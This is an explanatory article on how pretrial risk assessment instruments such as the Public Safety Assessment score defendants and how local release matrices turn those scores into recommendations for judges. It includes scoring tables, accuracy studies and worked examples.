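# How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Divide the Release Decision Between Judge and Algorithm

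## The pretrial release decision and how risk scores entered it

Pretrial release is the practice, in American criminal courts, of letting an arrested person go home while the case is pending. Soon after the arrest, a judge (here including magistrates and court commissioners) decides whether the person leaves jail and on what terms. American jails hold about 470,000 unconvicted people on any given day, according to Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*. Because no court has yet found the person guilty, the ruling rests largely on a forecast of whether they will return for court dates and whether the police will arrest them again before the case ends. Researchers call missed court dates and new arrests pretrial misconduct. In many courts the judge now receives a forecast from a risk assessment instrument, a fixed statistical formula that turns facts about the arrested person into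 a score, often accompanied by a recommendation.

### From booking to the judge

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on two drug possession charges, two traffic violations and a gun charge. District Judge Megan Thornton set bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent the next 83 days in jail, as McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025).

In the usual Kentucky procedure, as Albright describes it, a pretrial officer collects information about the person and the arrest after booking. Within 24 hours the officer presents it to a judge, usually over the phone, and the judge rules within a few minutes. Unlike in most states, prosecutors have no part in this first decision, so the judge relies only on the officer's account.

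Hearings in big-city courts tend to involve more people. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found a fairly fixed order of speaking. The pretrial officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarize the evidence and ask for an outcome, and the judge talks through the factors and rules. People who work in those courts said hearings last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most commonly five.

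Other places offer much less. *Counsel at First Appearance* (Vavonese and Watkins, 2025) reports that 26 states do not require a defence lawyer at this stage. In most of Texas, it says, neither a defence lawyer nor a prosecutor attends. The magistrate, who need not be a lawyer, has a police report and sometimes a criminal history, and in many rural counties the hearing takes about 30 seconds. Texas voters have since added a right to counsel at hearings on pretrial liberty to the state constitution, according to The Bail Project's *This Gideon Day, Let’s Make the Right to Legal Counsel a Reality*. In Philadelphia, where the public defender's office tries to represent everyone, the accused appears by video from a police station after about a minute with the lawyer.

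Where a court uses a risk instrument, the file also includes its results. The best-known instrument, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), draws on age, the current charge and criminal history. *Triage Score* (2026), a paper on a possible alternative to the PSA, lists the contents of the PSA printout: the scores, the nine facts behind them, the past events that produced those facts, and a recommendation from a locally written table. The judge can therefore, in principle, see where a score came from, but may not check it in a five-minute hearing.

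A judge's mildest option is to release the person on recognizance, which requires a promise to return but no money. Unsecured bail also lets the person go home at once, but the person forfeits a set sum for misconduct. The judge may add conditions such as a curfew or electronic monitoring. Money bail keeps the person in jail until someone pays. In most states a commercial bond company will put up the sum for a nonrefundable fee, usually a tenth of the total. Kentucky outlawed that business in 1976. In the gravest cases, the judge can refuse bail altogether. Kentucky judges do so in only about 1.8 percent of cases, Albright reports, but that figure badly understates how many people the decision keeps in jail, because it leaves out those who, like White, are held with bail set.

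### What the law lets the judge aim at

According to Albright, the legal objective is much the same across the country, which is to set the least restrictive conditions that will secure appearance in court and protect the public. Protecting the public usually means preventing new offences before trial. Albright reports that New York City was an exception as of March 2025, because its only legal objective was appearance in court. California used to have the same rule. Tennessee, by contrast, has a law that since July 2024 has made public safety the highest priority in setting bail. The University of Memphis (2025) found that local judicial commissioners granted recognizance less often and set higher bail after that date. However, their supervising judge changed on the same day, so the law may not be the cause.

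Because of these differences, a score for the chance of a new arrest is irrelevant where the law allows the judge to act only to ensure that the defendant appears in court.

The leading case on the federal constitutional limits of outright detention is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The Bail Reform Act of 1984 had allowed federal courts to detain people because they were dangerous. According to Farmer's article *United States v. Salerno* (1987), earlier law had allowed denial of bail only for capital cases, likely flight and threats against witnesses. An appeals court struck down the new power, but the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three.

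The power to detain that the Court upheld was limited. It applied to people charged with certain serious felonies, and the government had to show, by clear and convincing evidence at an adversary hearing, that no release conditions would reasonably assure the safety of others. The accused could request a lawyer, testify, present witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The Court's principle that liberty before trial is the norm, and detention the carefully limited exception, has since become standard language. Thurston County, Washington, for example, repeats it in its notice announcing the adoption of the PSA.

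These requirements are hard to meet in a hearing that lasts two minutes. In practice, money bail let a judge who wanted to hold someone do so without an adversary hearing on dangerousness, by setting an amount the person did not have.

The California Supreme Court addressed that practice on April 30, 2026, in *In re Kowalczyk*. Gerald Kowalczyk had tried to pay for a hamburger with six credit cards, at least three of which other people had lost, and the trial court set bail at $75,000. When he asked for release or lower bail, the judge cited his 64 prior convictions, most for misdemeanors, and denied bail entirely. He eventually pleaded no contest to one misdemeanor in exchange for time served. That made his petition moot, but the justices ruled anyway because the issue was important and likely to recur.

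The court's unanimous ruling allows a judge to deny bail in noncapital cases only for the felonies singled out in the state constitution, which involve violence, sexual assault or threats of great bodily harm, and only after finding clear and convincing evidence of a substantial likelihood of serious harm. For everyone else, if the judge decides that money is necessary, the amount must generally be "reasonably attainable" for that defendant. It need not be easy or convenient to pay, and the judge need not believe an unsupported claim of poverty. The court also confirmed that public safety comes first in bail decisions, although in 1973 it had held that the sole purpose of bail was to make sure defendants appeared in court.

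It is uncertain whether judges will comply. The same court had already held in 2021, in *In re Humphrey*, that judges must consider ability to pay. Afterwards a community group, Silicon Valley De-Bug, observed nearly 250 cases in three Bay Area counties and heard judges ask about a defendant's finances only once. The figure appears in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *California law limiting bail is clear. Will judges keep ignoring it?* (2026), by a lawyer who helped bring Humphrey, so it comes from people who took a side in the dispute. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, by contrast, argued in ABC7 San Francisco's *CA ruling making it difficult to keep repeat nonviolent offenders in custody* (2026) that the ruling could free more people accused of nonviolent offences. Jenkins cited a man charged with torturing a kitten who was released and then missed a court date.

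Risk scores can help with only part of what *Kowalczyk* requires. The judge has to weigh both the likelihood of appearance, which the PSA estimates, and the defendant's finances, which none of the PSA's nine inputs covers.

### How the scores came in

The first instruments were used to get people out of jail without bail. In the Manhattan Bail Project, which the Vera Foundation started in New York in 1961, interviewers awarded points for community ties such as a job, a settled address and family nearby. A defendant with enough points got a recommendation for release on recognizance. Baltimore had an instrument by 1966, according to Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a database whose compilers are critical of the tools. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. The version in force there from 2011, which McKay reproduces, still counted community ties. It added two points of risk for a defendant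 without a verified local address and a year's residence in the area.

Crowded jails gave officials another reason to adopt risk assessment instruments. According to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies*, a state commission found in 1989 that half of the people in Virginia's jails were awaiting trial or sentencing, and it recommended an instrument for judicial officers. But adoption was slow. Esthappan cites a count of only twelve jurisdictions with pretrial instruments at the turn of the century.

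The use of pretrial risk scores grew rapidly in the 2010s with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, paid for its development, and Kentucky became the first state to pilot it in 2013, according to The Intercept.

Much of the argument for risk scores was that judges decide in haste. In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues observe that judges make dozens of release decisions in one court session with limited information, and so fall back on intuition. They cite earlier experiments in which trial judges were as prone to mental shortcuts as other professionals. They argue that a score can keep a judge from relying on a hunch alone, because a judge who disagrees with the score has to stop and think why. This is plausible, but their study consisted of interviews and did not test it.

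Reformers also wanted similar cases to have similar outcomes, but bail rulings were hard to compare because judges so often gave no reasons. In *Some Observations*, Stemen and Griffin (2024) report on bond hearings observed in four Illinois counties before the state abolished money bail in September 2023. Judges stated no reason for between 49 and 88 percent of their decisions. When judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, did explain themselves, they most often mentioned the risk score and whether the defendant was on parole or probation. After the new law took effect, Stemen and Griffin never saw a judge rule on detention without giving reasons, and the median detention hearing lasted between 10 and 30 minutes, up from a routine of four to six. The new procedure caused these changes, since the risk score had already been available before the law.

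Risk scores also appealed to reformers as a way to decide who could safely go home without paying, since people were sitting in jail because they couldn't pay a few hundred dollars. Albright had unusually good evidence on such releases because Kentucky phased in automatic release between 2013 and 2017 for people with low scores who faced certain minor charges. Of those who would otherwise have had to post money bail, 47 percent got out within a day only because of the change. But 12 percent of those who would have come to court under money bail now missed a date, and 4.6 percent of those who would have avoided rearrest were rearrested. Unsecured bail, unlike money bail, did almost nothing to prevent misconduct.

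### What opponents feared

Civil rights groups feared that the formulas would make old inequalities look scientific. If police and courts have treated Black people more harshly, an instrument built on arrests and convictions will rate them as riskier. In 2018 more than 100 organizations signed a letter that raised such concerns and asked for an adversarial hearing, similar to the one described in *Salerno*, before any court detained someone or imposed supervision.

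Another objection is to prediction itself. The law professor Sandra Mayson told The Intercept that the tools were good for broad policy, such as deciding which kinds of defendants to release without a hearing, but could not show that any one person posed enough risk to justify detention. The outlet pointed to Cook County, where 99 percent of released defendants whom the PSA had rated high risk were not charged with a new violent crime. That figure leaves out nonviolent arrests and missed court dates, and it covers only the people whom judges chose to release. Still, it is a good reason not to read "high risk" as "probably violent".

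Some opponents had other motives. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2020) reported that the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail agents and their insurers, also accused the tools of racial bias. Its members lose business whenever a court releases someone without bail. Others feared too much leniency. Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* describes June Rodgers's 2017 lawsuit against the Arnold Foundation, which she filed after her son was shot and killed, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released following a PSA score.

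The defection reformers noticed most was that of the Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had endorsed risk assessment but announced in February 2020 that the tools could no longer be part of its reform efforts. Its *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019), a survey of 91 localities, had found that two in three counties used an instrument. Of those, half used it to set money bail, and nearly three in four used it to choose between release and detention, which the institute said was not what such tools were for.

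### How widespread the instruments are

Courts kept adopting the tools anyway. Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools*, based on research from around the time of that announcement, found the PSA in five states and 59 counties elsewhere, and estimated that over 60 percent of Americans lived somewhere that used a pretrial instrument. The newest list for the PSA alone, in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA*, includes four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities in 24 others. More than 90 of those 148 started in 2021 or later, including three in 2026, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota. The list comes from the project that helps courts adopt the PSA, and it records when each place started, so it may include some courts that have since stopped. No equally recent count covers all pretrial instruments.

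## How the instrument produces a score

The PSA can be scored by hand. It uses nine facts about the arrested person, each worth a few whole points. The points go into three totals: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the full list. Two of the nine facts have a variant that counts separately, so the table below has eleven rows of facts.

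| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
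| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The current charge affects only the violence total. It adds two points if the offence is on the local list of violent crimes, so a murder charge adds the same number of points as a lesser violent offence.

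A fixed conversion then turns the totals for missing court and for a new arrest into scores from 1 to 6. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at four points or more. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* prohibits courts from changing the points or merging the three results into one. The next table shows the conversion and how often people at each score missed court or were arrested again in the data behind the PSA. The percentages come from a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019) that Arnold Ventures reviewed.

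| Score | Points for missing court | Share who missed court | Points for new arrest | Share arrested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 15% | 1–2 | 15% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 3–4 | 23% |
| 4 | 3–4 | 31% | 5–6 | 30% |
| 5 | 5–6 | 35% | 7–8 | 48% |
| 6 | 7 | 40% | 9–13 | 55% |

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. She has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year, and she has never served a sentence. On the scale for missing court, she gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which convert to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, she gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, which convert to a score of 5. Her violence total is 2, so she is not flagged. If a prosecutor had dropped the pending charge the day before, her new-arrest score would have been 3, and the matching rate in the table would have been 23 percent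 instead of 48. Her score for missing court would still have been 4, because three and four points both convert to that score.

A person can get the violence flag without any convictions. A 20-year-old who faces a violent charge while another case is pending has 4 points (2 for the violent charge, 1 for age and 1 for the pending case), which is enough for the flag.

### Where the points came from

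The researchers Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the PSA. According to Stanford Law School, they started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from October 2001 to December 2011. They used only about half, because some records were incomplete and others concerned people who had stayed in jail until their cases ended and so had no chance to miss court or commit a new offence.

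The developers tested hundreds of facts, including employment, housing, family situation, drug use and mental health, and kept the nine that best predicted misconduct across jurisdictions. To set the points, they used logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other facts stay the same. An odds ratio of 3 for a pending charge, for instance, would mean a pending charge triples the odds of a new arrest. Lowenkamp told the Stanford team that they rounded these ratios to make scoring easier and to help the formula work in new places.

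The PSA uses no facts that require an interview, because they did not improve the predictions. The Manhattan Bail Project, by contrast, considered community ties. The PSA counts a pending charge, whatever its eventual outcome, but not an old arrest that never led to a conviction. It also excludes juvenile records, according to the Utah Judiciary's *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018).

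The missing half of the data is a weakness. If judges in the 2000s tended to jail people who looked dangerous for reasons absent from the records, such as a threat to a witness, the people they released were safer than the people they held with the same score. The rates in the table would then be too low for defendants as a whole. The data are also getting old, since they end when a 22-year-old arrested in 2026 was about seven.

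### One point in Kentucky

Kentucky used an instrument with twelve yes-or-no questions from March 2011 to July 2013, just before it adopted the PSA. Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013) traces the instrument to the Manhattan Bail Project's point scale, which the agency adopted in 1976 and adjusted for three decades on the advice of officers, jailers, clerks and judges. Nobody tested the scale against outcomes until 2009, when a research institute found that it did separate riskier defendants from safer ones and suggested the changes that led to the twelve questions.

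According to McKay, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, far more than any other factor. A prior conviction for felony escape added 3. An active warrant or earlier failure to appear added 2, as did prior misdemeanor convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified, settled local address. Six other factors added 1 each, including having no verified means of support. Totals of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

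A man with a pending case (7 points), a prior failure to appear (2), prior misdemeanor convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points, which is moderate risk. If he says he works for a roofer but the pretrial officer can't reach the roofer, his means of support are unverified. That adds one point, and at 14 he is high risk, even if he does have the job.

Kentucky judges saw only the risk level, not the number of points, so the judge would not have known how close the defendant was to the cutoff. A defendant with 14 points looked the same as one with 24 but different from one with 13. This mattered more after June 2011, when the state began attaching a recommendation to the level. Neither the roofer nor the drug history would count under the PSA.

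### What the number means

A score describes how often people with similar records got into trouble after release, but a judge can't use it to predict with certainty what a particular defendant will do. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, makes the same point. It followed 7,077 people whom the county had assessed since June 2023 and whose cases had closed. Of those with the lowest score for missing court, 14.5 percent missed a date and got a warrant for it, compared with 43.2 percent of those with the highest score. More than half of the highest-scoring group therefore never got such a warrant, and the score doesn't show whether a given defendant will be among them.

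The same score can also mean different things in different places. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. There, 10 percent of people who scored 1 missed court, the same as in the original data, but 51.5 percent of those who scored 6 did, compared with 40 percent in the original data. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the rate of missed court dates was nearly the same at every score. Definitions of a new arrest also vary. The official definition includes arrests in which the police only issue a citation, but Lovins and Magnuson counted only arrests that led to a jail booking.

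Researchers usually summarize an instrument's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen released person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect instrument would give 1. In Multnomah County the AUC for missing court was 0.633, so the PSA ranked about 63 percent of such pairs correctly.

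Evaluators disagree about whether an AUC of 0.63 is good. Lovins and Magnuson call 0.61 to 0.64 "acceptable" and say that AUCs above 0.70 are rare in criminal justice. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2019) uses a scale that labels 0.60 to 0.69 "poor". These labels are less informative than the AUC itself. An AUC of 0.63 is clearly better than chance, but it also means that the ranking is wrong in more than a third of pairs.

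Other results fall in a similar range. Severson and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 from a 2018 validation in Kentucky by DeMichele and colleagues. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69 for the three outcomes in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque. It also reports that a defendant's age, which can add two points to the new-arrest total, had almost no relation to that outcome there.

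In Multnomah County, accuracy in predicting missed court dates differed little between groups, with an AUC of 0.639 for men and 0.619 for women, and 0.630 for white, 0.607 for Black and 0.635 for Hispanic defendants. The type of case mattered more. The AUC was 0.631 for misdemeanors but only 0.587 for felonies, which Lovins and Magnuson class as weak. They suggest that felony cases last longer and have more hearings, which gives defendants more chances to miss one. The weak result matters because judges have the most reason to want a good forecast in felony cases. Similar AUCs also do not resolve the complaint about race, since a formula can rank people equally well within each group and still give one group higher scores.

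A more elaborate formula might not predict misconduct much better than a simple point system. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city with its own point-based instrument. The instrument's scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees. The records themselves may limit how accurately anyone can predict misconduct from them.

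The violence flag is the weakest part of the PSA. In the original data, 3.9 percent of people just below the threshold for a flag were arrested for a violent offence, compared with 4.3 percent of those just above it. Even at the top of the scale, the rate was only 11.1 percent. Severson and Ferguson report that the flag performed poorly for Black defendants in Bernalillo County. Multnomah County still computes the flag to test it, but leaves it out of the report to the judge because the courts there feared it would mislead.

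Like the original data, all these studies can measure misconduct only among people who were released. In Pierce County, Washington, 36 percent of people booked into jail stayed there, and those with higher scores were more likely to stay, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Release conditions also make the scores harder to evaluate. If a court supervises high scorers closely and they then come to court, the score will look like a false alarm.

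Poor records can also stop researchers from checking an instrument. Severson and colleagues received data on 53,268 cases from six New Mexico districts but had to drop about four-fifths of them. Some jails' release logs were handwritten or so badly scanned that software couldn't read them, and at least 40 percent of cases were missing a log. Race or ethnicity was missing from 65 percent of the cases they kept, so they could not test whether the PSA worked equally well across racial groups.

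### The people who supply the answers

Someone has to establish the facts before a formula can score them. In Kentucky under the old instrument, a pretrial officer conducted a voluntary interview with the arrested person in jail, tried to verify the answers, and looked up the person's cases in a statewide court database. When the agency moved from paper to computers in 2006, managers could see everyone's work for the first time, and they found more errors than they had expected. Kentucky Pretrial Services blames poor training and, in some cases, a "lackadaisical approach". The agency spent about two years fixing the problems, partly by sending lists of doubtful entries back to the counties and making every officer pass a test.

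Riley (2024) provides the closest look at this work in *Overriding (In)justice*, based on visits to eight jurisdictions and interviews with 74 people, mostly pretrial staff but also public defenders and a judge. Most of the material comes from Virginia, where pretrial agencies use the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. Unlike the PSA, it requires an interview and includes employment and drug history.

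Sometimes the interview never happens. Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail guards who didn't want to arrange a meeting were reporting that defendants had declined. A defendant who isn't interviewed arrives in court with no score, and a public defender told Riley that a note about a lack of cooperation "is used against the client".

When the interview does take place, officers still have to interpret the answers. One officer counted a defendant as employed at 20 hours of work a week, even if the job was off the books. A colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state manual lists signs of a history of drug abuse, such as past treatment, but does not say how far back to look. One officer relied on convictions, counselling and failed drug tests, while an officer elsewhere in the state relied on what defendants said in conversation.

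Some officers adjust their entries after seeing the result. One told Riley that when a defendant was on the edge between recommendations for and against release, "I will go back and play with it". The officer would change the entries for employment or drug history, see whether the recommendation moved, and then decide whether the change seemed legitimate. Nobody reading the final report would know the officer had done this. Riley's interviews can't show how common this is, but they show that a score near a threshold may already reflect an officer's opinion about what should happen.

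Officers can also disagree openly through an officer override, in which they recommend something other than what the instrument's result calls for and explain why. Virginia's guidelines ask officers to do this in no more than 15 percent of cases, though officers can get around the limit by noting aggravating or mitigating circumstances without formally overriding the result. One officer recommended jail for homeless heroin users for fear that they would die if released, a risk the instrument doesn't measure. Others worried about blame. One officer opposed release in rape cases regardless of the instrument's result, preferring to "let the judge override me" so that nobody could fault the agency for a later crime.

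Angelova and colleagues report that officers in the mid-Atlantic city recommended an override in about 8 percent of cases. A supervisor had to approve each one, and nearly all were harsher than the instrument's recommendation. Officers also noted aggravating factors in about 10 percent of cases, usually because they thought the person might harm someone. The fear of blame that Riley describes would explain why the overrides were nearly always harsher, although the officers may also have known things about some defendants that the instrument left out.

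### What software can and cannot fix

Dropping the interview removes many of these problems. Multnomah County gave up an instrument with three interview questions partly because its staff couldn't interview enough people before their first hearing. With the PSA it can score everyone booked into the jail.

Software can also do the arithmetic. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research strictly prohibits calculating PSA scores by hand because people make mistakes, although the Utah Judiciary's *Public Safety Assessment* page still offers a guide to manual scoring. In most places, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the software calculates the scores only after staff have searched databases and entered the nine answers.

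Some of those answers still require judgment. A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that the state had let each county fill in the software's fields however made most sense locally. Counties also differ on which crimes they count as violent, so the same record can produce a flag in one county but not in another.

The databases can also miss out-of-state records. Multnomah County's staff work from local and Oregon records, but Portland is across a river from Washington State. Unless someone searches further, a court date missed in Washington may not count, and the score will be too low. Salt Lake County's *Public Safety Assessment* page describes a search of both state and national criminal history databases, which should catch more. How often courts miss out-of-state records is unclear.

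Kentucky has gone furthest in making the process uniform. Since 2017, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026), separate staff have computed the score instead of the employee who deals with the defendant at the jail. Riley found that these assessors work in state-run call centres, where training and checking are easier. But pretrial officers also write the judge a report on the defendant's finances, past conduct and drug or alcohol history, and they can still argue for or against release by choosing what to stress.

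## How a score becomes a recommendation

A score is only a prediction, and people who agree on it can still disagree about what to do. Skog and Lacoe, in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*, point out that one county might recommend against releasing anyone with more than a 45 percent chance of arrest, while another might recommend intensive supervision for people whose chance is between 45 and 50 percent. They write that such policies have no empirical basis and reflect how much risk local officials will tolerate.

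Officials usually decide in advance which recommendation follows from each pair of scores, and they set this out in a release matrix. In a typical matrix, the score for missing court runs down the side of a grid and the score for a new arrest runs across the top. Each cell gives a level of release, and a second table lists the conditions for each level. Because the matrix is local, the same scores can lead to different recommendations depending on where the arrest took place.

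### Where to draw the line

Suppose that restricting a defendant causes a loss D, which includes everything from lost wages to an officer's time, that an act of misconduct causes a loss M, and that restriction always prevents misconduct. If people with a given score have a chance p of misconduct when released, releasing them causes an average loss of p × M per person, and restricting them causes a loss of D per person. Release is better when p × M is less than D, which means when p is below D/M. Restriction is unnecessary for everyone who would have behaved anyway, but the court can't tell who those people are, so it has to count D for all of them.

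*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) derives the same threshold, the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) expresses this ratio as a single number, the cost of detention "in units of crime prevented". Arrest data can't determine that number, because it depends on how bad people think jail is compared with crime.

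The Superior Court of Calaveras County, California, and the county's probation department print success rates in the margins of their *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. For new-arrest scores of 1 to 6, the chance of staying arrest-free is 91, 85, 78, 68, 55 and 47 percent, so the chance of a new arrest is 9, 15, 22, 32, 45 and 53 percent. If officials consider a new arrest four times as harmful as the restriction (M = 4D), the threshold is 25 percent, which falls between scores 3 and 4. If they consider it twice as harmful (M = 2D), the threshold is 50 percent, between scores 5 and 6. People who score 4 or 5 avoid the restriction in the second case but not in the first, although their estimated risk is the same in both.

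The threshold also depends on what officials count as a loss. Some might see no loss in a restriction that stops a crime, and count D only for people who would have behaved. They would then compare p × M with (1 − p) × D, and the threshold would drop to D/(D + M), which is 20 percent when M = 4D and 33 percent when M = 2D. On the Calaveras rates, each threshold moves down by one score.

Wrong percentages would also move the line. Neighboring Tuolumne County (2024) prints the same rates as Calaveras and explains that it is using rates from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA until local data become available. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that new users consider doing this. But local rates can be very different. Skog and Lacoe followed 9,881 San Francisco cases in which the defendant was released before the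 case ended, and found new-arrest rates far above the borrowed ones at every score.

| New-arrest score | Chance of arrest printed in Calaveras | Share arrested in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 49% |
| 3 | 22% | 55% |
| 4 | 32% | 62% |
| 5 | 45% | 68% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% |

With M = 4D and San Francisco's own rates, officials would have to restrict everyone, including people with the lowest score. With M = 2D, the line would fall between scores 2 and 3 instead of between 5 and 6. Skog and Lacoe counted misdemeanor arrests as well as felonies, anywhere in California, so officials might reasonably decide that the average new arrest does less harm than they had assumed. A committee that uses percentages from elsewhere may draw a line that doesn't match its own values.

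A real matrix also needs several thresholds, because D is much larger for a jail cell than for a text message. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) cites Stevenson and Mayson, who weighed costs and benefits and concluded that detention requires a risk well above 50 percent. The same 2026 paper reports that only 8 to 17 percent of people whom current instruments label high risk for violence go on to commit a violent offence. A court that detained all of them would hold roughly 6 to 12 people for each violent offence it prevented. To justify that, M would have to be at least 6 to 12 times D.

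### One defendant, six matrices

The 21-year-old shoplifter with a pending charge scored 4 for risk of missing court and 5 for risk of a new arrest, with no violence flag. The recommendation she receives depends heavily on the county.

Dane County, Wisconsin, had one of the simplest tables. It recommended a signature bond (a form of unsecured bail) if both scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise, according to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021). In Arizona, staff using the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015) added the two scores. A total of 5 or less meant release on recognizance, and 9 or more meant the maximum conditions if the judge released the person. Officials elsewhere filled in their grids cell by cell, as in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* and the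 standard version of the Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework* (2018). The right-hand column below shows her result without the pending charge, which would make her new-arrest score 3.

| Place | With the pending charge (4 and 5) | Without it (4 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | Reminders and phone check-ins | Reminders only |
| Tuolumne County | Reminders, monthly record checks and automated check-ins | Reminders and monthly record checks |
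| New Orleans | Two meetings and two calls a month | One meeting and one call a month |
| Utah (standard) | Face-to-face contact, weekly or monthly | One phone contact a month |
| Arizona (2015) | Maximum conditions if released | Second of three levels of conditions |
| Dane County | Cash bail | Signature bond |

The San Luis Obispo County Probation Department's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA) Decision-Matrix Framework (DMF)* (2021) would put her in its lowest level without the pending charge, but with the charge it would put her in its highest, where officers may visit her at home. Small differences in the record can therefore matter a great deal near a threshold, as they did between 13 and 14 points in Kentucky.

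If she had also served a jail sentence, her new-arrest score would rise two points to 6. At that score, Calaveras would add a monthly office visit, New Orleans would recommend a detention hearing, and Utah would recommend holding her without bail if the statute allowed it.

Only 25 of the 36 cells in a grid can apply to a defendant, because the two scores share factors. For instance, a person with a 6 for missing court must have a pending charge, a conviction and repeated missed court dates, which together produce at least a 4 for new arrests. Calaveras assigns its lightest level to 12 of those 25 cells, while New Orleans and Utah each assign theirs to four. These counts show how differently officials have interpreted the same scores, but not how many people are assigned the lightest level, since some cells may apply to more defendants than others.

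Officials also have to decide how to weigh a missed court date against a new arrest. Take one defendant who scores 5 for missing court and 3 for a new arrest, and another with the scores reversed. Arizona added the two scores, so both defendants got a total of 8 and the same conditions. New Orleans and Utah place the second defendant one level higher, which implies that officials there are more concerned about new arrests than missed court dates.

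The names of the levels can mislead because the same name can carry different conditions in different places. Utah's standard framework reserves its fifth level, PRL5, for people to be held without bail or released on maximum conditions. The Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework (Salt Lake County)* (2020) uses the same names but sets identical conditions for levels 3, 4 and 5: a daily automated call, two meetings or classes a month, court reminders and monitoring for new charges.

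One can also work backwards from a matrix to the values it implies. For a defendant with a score of 2 for missing court, regular phone contact starts at a new-arrest score of 5 in Calaveras but at 3 in New Orleans and Utah. On the printed rates, the Calaveras threshold lies between a 32 and 45 percent chance of a new arrest, which implies that an arrest is only two or three times as bad as a phone check-in. The New Orleans and Utah thresholds imply that it is about five to seven times as bad. Hardly anyone would accept either ratio if a phone call prevented a burglary. The officials must have considered other things, such as doubts about whether calls prevent arrests, or the number of calls their staff could make.

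### Who writes the matrix

Staffing plays a large part in the recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises local officials to list their supervision services before filling in the matrix, and to revise it when resources grow or shrink. According to the Utah Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County*, each county's framework depends on the supervision options available there. Seven Utah counties have written their own, and the other 22 use the standard one or are preparing to. A lighter recommendation may therefore mean that officials place a high value on liberty, or that the county has no staff to make supervision calls.

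The guide suggests a committee of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial and jail staff, court administrators, police and people who work with victims. Practice varies. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney helped develop the framework. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* describes the New Orleans release and supervision matrix as the work of judicial officers and local stakeholders. New Jersey's administrative office proposes changes, and the state's Supreme Court approves them.

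Under the guide, the committee imagines a typical person with each pair of scores and decides what that person should get. So officials who have never met the shoplifter have made part of the decision before she reaches the courtroom. Her judge can still order something else, which is why the guide calls the listed conditions "presumptive" rather than "recommendations". But the judge starts from the committee's answer and needs a reason to depart from it.

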